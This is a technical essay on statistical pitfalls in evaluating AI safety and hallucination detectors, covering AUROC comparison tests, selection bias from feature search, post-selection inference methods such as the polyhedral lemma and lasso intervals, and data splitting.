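The test statistic departs from its assumed distribution for two reasons. The fitted coefficients depend on all the patients, so the patients' scores are no longer independent, and the test overstates how much the difference varies. The regression also fits the sign of the new coefficient to the data, so a useless marker usually raises AUROC when it should lower it half the time. In one set of simulations, the statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23, rather than the assumed 0 and 1. The high mean alone would cause false alarms, but the variance is so small that the statistic almost never reaches the threshold.

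The test therefore misses real improvements. With 500 patients and a second marker as strong as the first, it detected the improvement 39% of the time, while a Wald test, which divides the marker's regression coefficient by its standard error, detected it 91% of the time. Demler and colleagues had already shown that, with Gaussian features and a linear discriminant, the population AUROCs are equal only if the new feature's coefficient is zero, so testing the coefficient also tests whether the AUROCs differ. Michael later derived the distribution of the AUROC difference for a useless feature under more general conditions in *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values*. The difference generally isn't normally distributed, and it usually shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

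Comparing models by cross-validation can produce false positives. Cross-validation splits the data into folds, trains a detector on all but one, scores the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. No detector scores an example it trained on, but the training sets overlap heavily, so the results still depend on each other. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, built pairs of models with the same expected performance by scrambling equal shares of the labels. On a dataset of forest types, DeLong's test indicated a difference in 21% of comparisons after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and in 77% after 30 rounds. Of 210 biomedical papers that compared models using results from the folds, 204 used a test that ignores this dependence.

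A held-out test set removes both problems, though Seshan and colleagues still object to using the test there. A useless feature's coefficient is zero in the population, but its estimate is never exactly zero, so including the feature adds noise to the score and gives the detector a slightly lower true AUROC than the one without it. In Seshan and colleagues' simulations with an informative first marker, the rate of significant results ranged from 2% to 9%. Their objection matters to a researcher asking whether a feature carries information, but the test works as intended for a developer who wants to know which of two finished detectors ranks new examples better.

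### The best of many useless features

All of these tests assume that the researcher picked the feature before seeing the results. Suppose instead that the researcher scores many features separately and reports the best. For a feature with no relation to the label, $\theta=0.5$ and the standard error simplifies to

$$\text{SE}_0=\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}},$$

which is 0.058 for 50 examples per class. A single useless feature will usually land between 0.39 and 0.61. The largest of $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, $c_N$ standard errors above the mean, so the best of $N$ useless features has an expected AUROC of about

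$$0.5+c_N\,\text{SE}_0.$$

For 21 features $c_N$ is 1.89, and for 10,000 it is 3.85.

| Examples per class | Standard error of a useless feature | Expected best of 21 | Expected best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

$c_N$ grows very slowly with the number of features, so going from 21 candidates to 10,000 only doubles the optimism. Quadrupling the sample size halves it, which cancels that increase.

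The calculation assumes that the features are independent, which is rarely true of text statistics or activations. Correlation between features lowers the best AUROC expected by chance. If the AUROCs of 21 useless features all correlate at 0.5, the expected best falls from 0.61 to 0.58, and if the 21 features are copies of one another, it is the same as for a single feature. The figures for independent features therefore overstate the effect of chance when features are correlated. A researcher can get a better estimate for a particular dataset by shuffling the labels and repeating the search.

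Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched 24,576 latents using 61 failures and 239 successes, which gives a standard error of 0.041 for a useless latent. Even under the pessimistic benchmark, the best of that many independent useless latents would reach only about 0.67. Their top latent reached 0.839, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the first jump on their curve. The 0.67 is probably too high, because a rarely active latent gives most prompts the same score, and ties reduce the spread.

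Chance selection usually raises the AUROC less at later steps on a curve. In the Gaussian model, a useless feature adds the square of its accidental mean difference to $\Delta^2$. With 50 examples per class and a variance of 1, that difference has a standard error of 0.2, and the largest among 21 useless features is about 0.44 in either direction. Adding that feature to a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 raises $\Delta^2$ from 0.91 to 1.10 and the AUROC, measured on the same examples, to 0.77. Adding the best of 10,000 useless features would raise the AUROC to 0.81. A search over 21 features can therefore raise the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.61 at the first step but typically adds only 0.02 at this later one. However, forward selection repeats the search at every step, so the small gains accumulate.

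### Other choices that raise the result

Choosing the sign of a feature after seeing the labels doubles the number of candidates, which makes the most difference when there are few. With 50 examples per class, it raises the average AUROC of a single useless feature from 0.50 to 0.55. The average for the best of 21 useless features rises from 0.61 to 0.63, and for the best of 10,000 from 0.72 to 0.73.

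Researchers also choose which point on the curve to report. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* describes two ways this can go wrong. The more severe error is ordering the features using all the data, including the examples that will later score them. The milder one is ordering them properly but then reporting performance at whichever number of features scored best. If the true curve is flat at 0.75 over 20 settings, and each setting is scored on 50 examples per class with errors that correlate at 0.9, the measured peak will be about 0.03 too high.

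Picking out the largest jump has a similar effect. If none of 20 steps has a real effect, each has a paired standard error of 0.022 and the errors are independent, the largest step will be about 0.04 on average. A researcher who scans the curve for its largest step should therefore expect a jump of about that size from chance alone. Since this is nearly two standard errors from zero, the step would often appear significant if tested on its own.

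Training also adds randomness through the seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. If AUROC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of five runs will on average score about 0.012 above the mean. Picking the best run inflates the measured jump when researchers rerun the detector with the new feature until it trains well but run the baseline only once.

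Choosing the metric after seeing the results also inflates the reported effect. With three metrics whose errors correlate at 0.5, reporting whichever shows the biggest effect adds about 0.6 standard errors. In Yu and colleagues' ablation of their agent-security detector, the most important feature group depended on whether the metric was AUROC, F1 or attacks blocked.

Two signs, 20 feature counts, five seeds and three metrics make 600 versions of one result. Because these versions are highly correlated, picking the best one inflates the result far less than picking the best of 600 independent attempts would, but no simple formula gives the size of this bias. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* measured it for gene-expression data by shuffling the class labels 20 times and recording, for each shuffle, the lowest cross-validated error among 124 combinations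 of classifier, number of genes and selection method. On shuffled data from a prostate-cancer study with two classes of nearly equal size, the median of these lowest errors was 41%, although no classifier can do better than about 50% on random labels.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, explain why an unbiased measure of performance doesn't prevent this. Cross-validated performance may be right on average for each setting, but the researcher keeps the setting with the highest value, which tends to include a lucky error. This optimism grows with the variance of the measure, so they argue that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias in a measure used for selection. In the table above, every useless feature has an unbiased AUROC, but the best of 21 is 0.11 too high with 50 examples per class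 and only 0.02 too high with 1,000.

Cawley and Talbot found that overfitting through model selection often changed performance by as much as switching to a different learning algorithm. They also criticised a common protocol that tunes a model on the first few random splits of a dataset and reuses the settings on all the splits. The test examples in later splits include training examples from the early ones, so the tuning has already used them. Ablation studies can repeat this mistake by fixing a feature order on the first split and averaging the ablation curve over many splits.

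### Why cross-validation after feature selection doesn't help

Researchers often defend a selected feature set by saying that they cross-validated the final detector. This protects against one kind of overfitting, in which a detector memorises its training examples, but not against bias from feature selection if they first selected the features using all the examples.

The statistician David Freedman demonstrated the underlying problem without cross-validation in his 1983 paper, *A note on screening regression equations*. The paper concerns feeding the results of one procedure into another on the same data, as Alexej (2017) describes it in *Freedman's paradox*. Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, using one column as the outcome and the other 50 as explanatory variables (*Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, 2010).

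Freedman first regressed the outcome on all 50 variables. The $R^2$ was 0.50, the value expected by chance with so many variables, and the regression as a whole was far from significant ($p=0.53$). Only one coefficient was significant at the 5% level. He then kept the 15 variables with $p$-values below 0.25 and fitted the regression again on the same rows. The $R^2$ was now 0.36 with a $p$-value of 0.0005, and six of the 15 coefficients were significant at that level. A reader who saw only the second output could not tell that the first regression had taken place.

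A similar calculation for a detector shows that holding out examples in the second step would not have fixed this. Suppose a researcher has 50 examples per class and 10,000 independent useless features, each with a variance of 1. The researcher keeps the features with the largest mean differences between the classes and weights each by its mean difference. The AUROCs below are approximate values from the Gaussian model.

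| Features kept | Scored on the training examples | Cross-validated after selection | Scored on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Cross-validation removes only 0.01 or 0.02 of an optimism of more than 0.35. The researcher chose these features because their averages differ between the 50 unsafe and 50 safe examples. That accidental difference runs through the whole sample, so on average it is present both in the nine folds that train the detector and in the tenth that scores it. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that resampling that starts after the selection can't measure the selection's effect, because it doesn't capture how the selection would have changed with other data.

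Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the latents before cross-validating, so the table implies that selection could easily have produced their curve's 0.09 rise in AUROC from one latent to 100. Their first latent performs too well to be luck, but the later part of the curve is weak evidence that the other 99 add anything.

*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed the same problem in published medical research. Several teams had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours almost perfectly. Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two of the datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes.

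When Ambroise and McLachlan chose genes by forward selection on all the samples, a linear classifier using three genes had a cross-validated error of 6.5% on the colon data and 0% on the leukaemia data, in agreement with the earlier reports. When they repeated the selection inside each of ten training sets, the error was about 15% on the colon data with more than seven genes, and about 5% on the leukaemia data. They had first narrowed each dataset to its 400 top-ranked genes and didn't correct for the small bias from that step, so even these errors may be slightly too low. For backward elimination, they also split the colon data into halves, choosing genes and training the classifier on one half and testing it on the other. The average error over 50 such splits never fell below 17.5%.

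They also randomly reassigned the tumour and normal labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene could predict the label, and ran backward elimination on each version. Cross-validation after selection gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and around 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the error was between 40% and 45%, as expected for random labels in classes of unequal size.

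On the real labels, error stayed roughly constant while backward elimination discarded genes, then rose sharply once about 64 remained. This bend also appeared in the corrected estimates, which is good reason to think it was real. But the uncorrected curve also rose on shuffled labels, from almost no error at 128 genes to around 10% at eight. An uncorrected curve can therefore bend as if important features had been removed, even when none of the features is informative.

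### A hallucination audit with five correct answers

Detector studies can run into these limits even with datasets that look reasonably large, because precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four hallucination detectors on compressed versions of two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each model answered 200 trivia questions without reference material. Llama got 12 right and Qwen got five.

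With five correct answers and 195 wrong ones, Qwen's 200 questions give AUROC a null standard error of 0.13, about the same as 20 questions with ten of each. Each correct answer accounts for a fifth of the AUROC, so moving one of them from the safest place in a detector's ranking to the middle lowers AUROC by 0.10.

| Detector | AUROC on Llama (95% interval) | AUROC on Qwen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
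| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Lexical overlap | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

The token margin uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer. The other three detectors compare the answer with five more answers to the same question. One measures shared wording, one counts the different meanings, and one looks for contradictions. Mittal and Mittal obtained the intervals with a bootstrap, re-estimating AUROC on examples drawn with replacement from the data. The intervals are 0.13 to 0.36 wide.

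Mittal and Mittal's main result is that the ranking of the four detectors "actively inverts" between Qwen and Llama, with a rank correlation of −0.80. The best detector on Qwen is the worst on Llama. But four detectors can be ordered in only 24 ways, and four of those give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would look at least this inverted one time in six. The four Qwen results also lie within 0.036 of each other, and the narrowest interval is more than three times that wide. The audit supports its advice to retest a detector on the model it will be used with, but it doesn't establish that the true rankings are opposite. Mittal and Mittal themselves note that no detector is distinguishable from the runners-up on either model.

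The audit also tested the four detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using automatically labelled answers. All four scored near chance on both models. Seven of the eight intervals included 0.5, and the eighth, for SelfCheckGPT on Llama, ran from 0.513 to 0.665. Even if every detector were useless, eight independent tests at the 5% level would have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. Mittal and Mittal rightly treat the SelfCheckGPT result as noise, but a paper that reported only that test would have had a significant finding.

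Mittal and Mittal's conclusion that the lexical detector matches the more compute-intensive ones is less secure, because it relies on overlapping intervals for separate AUROCs even though the detectors scored the same answers. On Llama, the lexical detector's AUROC is 0.145 higher than semantic entropy's. A paired bootstrap, which would resample the questions and recompute that difference each time, could show whether the difference is real, and Mittal and Mittal have released the individual scores needed to run it.

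## Can p-values and intervals be corrected after the features have been chosen?

Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals don't account for the search that picked a feature, so the chosen feature's p-value tends to be too small and its interval tends to lie too far from zero. Statisticians have developed corrections that let a researcher choose and test features on the same labelled examples. Nearly all concern coefficients in a linear regression, so they don't apply directly to an increase in AUROC.

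### Why the obvious repair fails

No method can reliably make the obvious correction, which is to work out how the final estimate varies under the whole procedure, including selection, and build an interval from that. Leeb and Pötscher (2007) prove this in *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*

Suppose a researcher has two correlated features and drops the second if its estimated coefficient is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. If the true coefficient is zero, the researcher keeps the feature 5% of the time. If it is two standard errors from zero, the researcher keeps it 52% of the time, and at three standard errors 85%. When the second feature is dropped, the first feature's estimated coefficient absorbs part of its effect. That estimate therefore follows a mixture of two distributions, in proportions that depend on how many standard errors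 the second feature's true coefficient is from zero. The researcher can estimate that number only to within about two in either direction. A larger sample doesn't help, because it shrinks the standard error and the same problem then occurs at smaller coefficients.

For any fixed set of true coefficients, a researcher can estimate the distribution of the post-selection estimator with accuracy that improves as the sample grows. But Leeb and Pötscher show that at every large sample size, the same estimate is badly wrong for some other possible coefficients, with probability close to 1. Their result covers selection by stepwise tests or by Akaike's information criterion (AIC, a score that trades goodness of fit against the number of features), and it applies to every form of resampling, including the bootstrap. *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*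 extends the result to the distribution conditional on the selected model.

Valid intervals are still possible because they don't require knowing the full distribution. A researcher can make the interval wide enough for the worst case, or use a test statistic whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown coefficients.

### A coefficient or a jump

Before correcting an interval, the researcher has to decide what it should contain. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, distinguish two views. In the full-model view, each feature has one true coefficient, in an equation with all the features, and dropping a feature means estimating its coefficient as zero. In the submodel view, each set of features has its own coefficients. Their example is predicting who will buy a gadget. Younger people may be less likely to buy it overall but more likely at any given income,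 so the slope for age changes sign when income is added to the model, and both slopes are correct.

The submodel view suits ranking curves, where each step compares two particular sets of features. It also produces $p\,2^{p-1}$ possible target coefficients for $p$ features, or about 92 trillion for 42 features.

A valid interval for a feature's coefficient is not a valid interval for the increase in AUROC from adding that feature. Demler and colleagues showed that, in the Gaussian model, a test of the coefficient is also a test for an increase in AUROC. But the coefficient alone doesn't determine the size of the increase. Suppose the first feature has an AUROC of 0.760 alone and the second has a coefficient of 1 when both are in the model. Adding the second raises AUROC by 0.08 if the two are uncorrelated within each class, but by only 0.02 if they correlate at 0.9.

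### Intervals that cover every possible choice

Berk and colleagues' own solution is to widen the intervals until they are safe under any choice. For feature $j$ in model $M$, the interval is

$$\hat\beta_{j,M}\pm K\cdot\text{SE}(\hat\beta_{j,M}),$$

where $K$ is large enough that, with 95% probability, the intervals for all coefficients in all submodels contain their targets at once. Whichever model the researcher then picks, its intervals are among those that $K$ protects. This holds even if the researcher chose by looking at a plot or changed the selection rule halfway through. The method doesn't need any of the linear models to be correct, but it does need Gaussian errors of equal variance and a separate estimate of that variance.

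How much wider the intervals must be depends on how the features correlate. As the number of features $p$ grows, $K$ can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{\log p}$ or as fast as $\sqrt p$. For 42 features and a known error variance, $K$ is between 3.2 and 7.6, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary interval's width would therefore take between 2.7 and 15 times as many examples. Berk and colleagues can compute $K$ accurately by simulation for up to about 20 features and offer looser upper bounds beyond that.

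Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*, tested these intervals on simulated data with 4 or 17 variables. They set the intervals to give false positives 10% of the time, but the actual rate was mostly below 5%, so the intervals were wider than necessary for the selection method in use. In a detector paper, the intervals would also cover the choice of any subset of the listed features, but not a choice between random seeds, metrics or types of detector.

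### Two candidates

The alternative is to correct only for the selection that took place. Suppose a researcher scores each of two independent features by dividing the difference between its class means by the standard error of that difference. Each score is then roughly normal with variance 1, and has mean 0 if the feature is useless. The researcher keeps the feature with the higher score, 2.2. An ordinary one-sided test gives $p=1-\Phi(2.2)=0.014$.

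However, the researcher would only have tested this feature if it had beaten the other one. If the loser scored $\ell$, the relevant comparison is with useless features that score above $\ell$:

$$p=\frac{1-\Phi(2.2)}{1-\Phi(\ell)}.$$

If the loser scored 0.5, then $p=0.0139/0.3085=0.045$, and if it scored 1.9, then $p=0.0139/0.0287=0.48$. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, points out that this corrected p-value is the winner's ordinary p-value divided by the loser's. If the winner is useless, its ordinary p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the loser's.

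| Method | Loser's score | p-value | 95% lower bound for the winner's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | any | 0.014 | 0.56 |
| Simultaneous | any | 0.028 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.07 |
| Conditional | 1.9 | 0.48 | −7.8 |

A good runner-up can make the winner's p-value large because the conditional test treats the runner-up's score as fixed and uses only the winner's margin over it. A p-value of 0.48 therefore means that a margin of 0.3 is unremarkable, and it isn't evidence that the winner is useless. Two useless features would both score at least 1.9 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tries, so the data are good evidence that at least one of the features works.

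In this example the simultaneous test does better in both cases. With $N$ independent candidates, the conditional test gives the smaller p-value only when the runner-up's own p-value is above about $1/N$. For 21 candidates, the runner-up must score below about 1.7. The conditional test is therefore most useful when one feature scores far above a large set of mostly useless ones. Its result is then close to that of an ordinary test, however many features the researcher searched.

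### From two candidates to forward selection

In *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014), Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues apply the same idea to each step of forward selection. They treat the feature values as fixed and the outcomes $y$ as Gaussian, with unknown means and a known variance $\sigma^2$.

They start by writing the selection as a list of linear inequalities. With three features, forward selection picks the third one first, with a positive coefficient, exactly when

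$$\frac{X_3^\top y}{\lVert X_3\rVert}\ge\pm\frac{X_1^\top y}{\lVert X_1\rVert}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{X_3^\top y}{\lVert X_3\rVert}\ge\pm\frac{X_2^\top y}{\lVert X_2\rVert}.$$

Those are four linear inequalities in $y$. Each later step adds more, using what remains of the outcomes and features after regressing them on the features already chosen. After $k$ steps there are $2pk-k^2-k$ inequalities, so ten steps with 42 features give 730. Together they define a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and every $y$ inside it leads the procedure to choose the same features in the same order with the same signs.

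Next, the researcher writes the coefficient to be tested as a weighted sum of the outcomes, $v^\top y$. Imagine changing $y$ so that this coefficient rises or falls while everything unrelated to it stays fixed. At some point $y$ leaves the polyhedron, and forward selection would have made a different choice. The polyhedral lemma states that $y$ is inside the polyhedron only if $v^\top y$ lies between two limits, $\mathcal V^{\text{lo}}$ and $\mathcal V^{\text{up}}$, and that these limits are independent of $v^\top y$. Given the selection and the limits, the coefficient therefore follows a normal distribution cut off at both ends, called a truncated Gaussian. With $\tau=\sigma\lVert v\rVert$, the one-sided p-value is

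$$p=\frac{\Phi(\mathcal V^{\text{up}}/\tau)-\Phi(v^\top y/\tau)}{\Phi(\mathcal V^{\text{up}}/\tau)-\Phi(\mathcal V^{\text{lo}}/\tau)}.$$

If the true coefficient is zero, this p-value is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, at any sample size and even if the linear model is wrong. Holding the rest of the data fixed removes the unknown quantities that caused the problem in Leeb and Pötscher's theorems. To get a confidence interval, the researcher repeats the test for other values of the coefficient and keeps the values that the test doesn't reject.

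The two-candidate test is a special case, with $\tau=1$, no upper limit and a lower limit equal to the loser's score. The lemma also covers correlated candidates. If their scores have correlation $r$ and the winner leads by $g$, the lower limit is $g/(1-r)$ below the winner's score. With scores of 2.2 and 1.9 and a correlation of 0.9, the limit is −0.8 and the p-value is 0.018, compared with 0.48 if the scores were uncorrelated. The correction is therefore mild when the winner and loser are highly correlated.

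Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on data from 67 men with prostate cancer, using eight measurements to predict the level of PSA, a protein in the blood. The first four steps gave these p-values.

| Measurement added | Ordinary p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour volume | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Prostate weight | below 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Invasion of the seminal vesicles | 0.019 | 0.184 |
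| Benign enlargement | 0.021 | 0.172 |

All four look significant before correction, but only two do afterwards.

These p-values don't determine where the researcher should stop. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest three stopping strategies but have little theory for choosing between them. On the prostate data, the first strategy kept three measurements, the second kept two and the third kept one.

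Choosing the largest jump on the curve is a further selection that the step-by-step p-values don't account for. The same method can correct for it if the curve plots squared error, but not if it plots AUROC, which lacks the required form. With squared error, once the signs are fixed, each step's improvement is the square of a positive linear function of $y$, so the condition that a given step was the largest adds only a few more linear inequalities.

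### The lasso

The lasso is a form of regression that adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2016) shows that the values of $y$ for which the lasso selects a given set of features with given signs also form a polyhedron. The lasso makes that selection when the chosen coefficients have those signs and no unchosen feature correlates too strongly with the remaining error. Both conditions are linear in $y$, so the truncated Gaussian applies again.

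Their intervals have 95% coverage among all the datasets in which the lasso would have selected the same model, so on average no more than 5% of the intervals a researcher reports will miss their targets. Berk and colleagues' intervals meet a stricter standard, with at most a 5% chance that at least one of the reported intervals misses.

The theory requires $\lambda$ to be fixed in advance, but researchers normally tune it by cross-validation on the same outcomes. In Kammer and colleagues' simulations, tuning did little harm to the standard lasso, whose 90% intervals typically covered their targets 87% to 89% of the time. It did more harm to the adaptive lasso, which penalises weak features more heavily and typically had 84% coverage in the simpler simulations.

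### Very long intervals

The lower bound of −7.8 in the two-candidate example is typical of a narrow win. When the gap $g$ between the winner's and loser's scores is small, the bound lies about $3/g$ below the winner's score, so a gap of 0.1 would put it about 30 below.

Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, prove that a two-sided interval has infinite expected length whenever the truncated Gaussian has a cut-off on at least one side. The length grows like one over the estimate's distance from the cut-off, and estimates close to the cut-off are common enough to make the average infinite. Lasso intervals that condition on the signs always have infinite expected length. Intervals that condition only on the selected set also did in most of their simulations, except when the lasso kept nearly all the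 features or nearly none.

Many intervals can be short even when the average length is infinite, but very long ones are not rare. Far enough into the tail, the length that one interval in 1,000 exceeds is at least about ten times the length that one in 100 exceeds. In Kammer and colleagues' 17-variable simulations, 26% of runs with the tuned lasso gave unstable intervals, mostly ones that didn't contain their own point estimate, and 2% gave infinitely wide ones. Including one weak predictor could make the intervals for every selected variable extremely wide.

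### Why the method doesn't fit most detectors

Safety labels take only two values, so their errors aren't Gaussian. Treating them as Gaussian is probably tolerable for a linear detector with many examples of each class, because least squares on labels coded 0 and 1 gives weights proportional to those of a linear discriminant. The approximation is less convincing with a few dozen failures or with features that are rarely active.

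The larger obstacle is describing the selection event, the set of labels that would have led to the same choice of feature. If the researcher adds whichever feature gives a retrained neural network the highest AUROC, no short list of linear inequalities describes that set. The quantity of interest, a difference between two AUROCs, isn't a weighted sum of the labels either. A researcher could run forward selection with linear regression on the same features and correct the resulting p-values exactly, but they would apply to the regression's steps and not to the neural network's curve.

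### Softening the cut-off

Sood's framework shows how some of these limits could be relaxed. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the researcher selects a feature for testing when its ordinary p-value is $x$. The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{sel}}=\frac{\int_0^p s(x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 s(x)\,dx}.$$

If a researcher reports only jumps with $p$ below 0.05, then $s(x)$ is 1 up to 0.05 and 0 above it, so the correction divides the p-value by 0.05. A published p-value of 0.014 becomes 0.28. Sood proves that the formula works for most common tests, including permutation tests, which compare a result with those from shuffled labels and can use AUROC directly. But the original p-value must remain valid given whatever else affected the selection, and this often fails when the selection depends on how other, correlated features scored on the same examples.

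In the two-candidate example, $s(x)$ drops suddenly from 1 to 0 at the loser's p-value. Adding random noise to the data before the selection, then testing on the original data, makes the drop gradual. Suppose the researcher adds independent noise of variance 1 to both scores and picks the feature with the higher noisy score. If the feature that originally scored 2.2 still beats the one that scored 1.9, its corrected p-value is 0.07 instead of 0.48. However, the selection is less reliable, since the noise would make the other feature win 42% of the time. Kivaranovic and Leeb describe randomisation as a remedy for long intervals, though the calculations are harder than for the basic polyhedral method.

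If the selection procedure is too complicated to analyse, a researcher can in principle estimate $s(x)$ by rerunning the procedure on many altered versions of the data and recording how often it produces the same selection. Sood cites work on learning unknown selection probabilities. This approach could cover a black-box search, including one that uses AUROC and neural networks, but it takes a lot of computation. For example, a thousand reruns of a full forward pass over 42 features would require 903,000 fits. Every choice must also be automated, because a researcher can't rerun a decision made by eye.

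Conditioning on less information is another way to gain power. Tibshirani and colleagues condition on the order in which the features entered and on their signs, although a researcher may care only about the final set. Sugiyama, Duy and Takeuchi (2021), in *More Powerful and General Selective Inference for Stepwise Feature Selection*, vary the tested coefficient across its whole range, rerun forward selection wherever its path changes, and keep every interval that produces the same final set. The Gaussian is then truncated to several intervals instead of one, so the estimate usually lies farther from the truncation limits.

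In their simulations, this method had more power than the original while keeping false positives at the intended rate. On subsamples of three real datasets, it gave the smaller p-value in 56% to 77% of cases where the two methods differed. The gain may be smaller for a ranking curve, because a claim about one step depends on which feature entered at that step and which were already in the model.

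Sood also examines hybrid inference, which combines the simultaneous and conditional approaches. A crude version runs both tests at half the error rate, which is the same as doubling the smaller p-value. In the two-candidate example this gives 0.055 whether the loser scored 0.5 or 1.9, so a close runner-up no longer makes the p-value large. Hybrid inference always improves on the crude version, but Sood finds that the improvement can't be large.

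### φ-test and AICO

Two recent methods can test the significance of features in any trained model, including nonlinear models. Both test something other than an increase in AUROC, and the difference matters more for the first method.

*φ-test* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) starts with SHAP values, which use Shapley's method to divide each prediction among the features. It keeps the features with the largest average SHAP values, fits a linear regression to the model's own outputs using the lasso or forward selection, and applies the truncated Gaussian to the remaining coefficients.

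The test therefore concerns a linear approximation to the model's behaviour. It doesn't use the true labels, so a detector trained on random labels, with an AUROC of 0.5 on new data, could still have highly significant features. The theory also treats the model and its inputs as fixed, which makes the outputs fixed too and leaves no random error for the Gaussian to describe. The apparent error is the part of the model that isn't linear. If the model were exactly linear in the selected features, that part would vanish and every non-zero coefficient would be infinitely significant.

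In experiments on four tabular regression datasets, Kim and colleagues selected features on one half of the training data and ran ordinary t-tests on the other half, so they didn't test the truncated Gaussian. On one dataset, where boosted decision trees predicted the strength of concrete, a linear model with the φ-test's five features reached 65.2% of the full model's $R^2$. Taking the five features with the largest SHAP values gave the same figure.

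*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) does use the labels. It replaces one feature's value with a baseline, such as the feature's average in the training data, and records how much better the trained model scores on each test example with the real value, by a measure such as log loss. The null hypothesis is that the median improvement is zero or less. If that is true, each example has at most an even chance of showing an improvement, so the test counts how many do. With 100 test examples, 59 improvements are enough for significance at the 5% level. Correcting for tests of 42 features raises that threshold to 66.

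This sign test needs no Gaussian assumption, no linear model and no retraining. In a simulation with 12 relevant and 7 irrelevant features, AICO detected every relevant feature in all ten runs and never flagged an irrelevant one. But Giesecke and colleagues used 500,000 test examples, far more than most detector studies have.

The median can also be a poor summary for a safety detector, because a feature may help catch a rare kind of attack but do nothing on most examples. The top latent in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study fired on only 45 of 300 prompts. If the baseline were zero, the latent's most common value, masking it would change nothing on the other 255 prompts. The median improvement would then be zero, and AICO could not find the latent significant, even though it has an AUROC of 0.839 alone. If the baseline were the latent's average value, the result would depend on very small changes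 on the prompts where it doesn't fire. Conversely, a tiny improvement on slightly more than half of the examples becomes significant if the test set is large enough.

Like Merrick's method, AICO keeps the detector fixed, so two features that are near-copies can both come out significant. The older LOCO test (leave out covariates) is more like a step on a ranking curve, because it retrains the model without the feature. It then compares the two models' losses on each test example. In the same simulation, LOCO also detected every relevant feature, with two false detections in 70 opportunities at the 5% level. Both tests work with any kind of detector and any method of choosing its features, as long as the test examples weren't used for training or for choosing features.

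## How can choosing features be kept apart from testing them?

The simplest method is data splitting. Before doing anything else, the researcher randomly divides the labelled examples into selection data, used to choose the features, and confirmation data, used only to test them. Ordinary tests on the confirmation data are then valid without correction.

### Splitting the examples

For a claim about a jump, the researcher uses the selection data to order the features, fix their signs, choose the number of features $k$ and tune the detector. The researcher then writes down one claim, for example that adding answer length as the fourth feature raises AUROC. Finally, the researcher trains the detectors with and without that feature on the selection data and scores both once on the confirmation data. DeLong's paired test suits this comparison because both detectors are fixed before they score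 the confirmation examples.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten point out in *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) that splitting the data works for any selection rule, even improvised, unrecorded exploration. But splitting stops protecting the test as soon as a confirmation result influences a choice. If the jump fails to appear and the researcher tries another feature, a second test on the same examples is no longer a confirmation.

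*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), a study that predicts life outcomes, splits its sample of 4,242 in half. The researchers developed their methods on one half and left the other unused. They plan to finalise every modelling decision after peer review and then run the procedure once on the unused half.

Splitting the data makes the test less precise. With 50 examples per class, an equal split leaves 25 per class for the test, which raises the standard error of an AUROC of 0.75 from 0.049 to 0.069. If the errors of neighbouring points correlate at 0.9, the standard error of a jump between them rises from 0.022 to 0.031, so an observed jump of 0.05 is 1.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2.3. After the split, a true jump would have to be about 0.08 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

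Splitting the data in half also makes selection less reliable. Among 10,000 independent useless features, about a dozen would have an AUROC above 0.75 by chance with 25 examples per class, while with 50 per class there would usually be none. Rarely active latents can also be impossible to test after the split. If a latent fires on only three examples, there is about a 1 in 8 chance that none of them is in the confirmation half.

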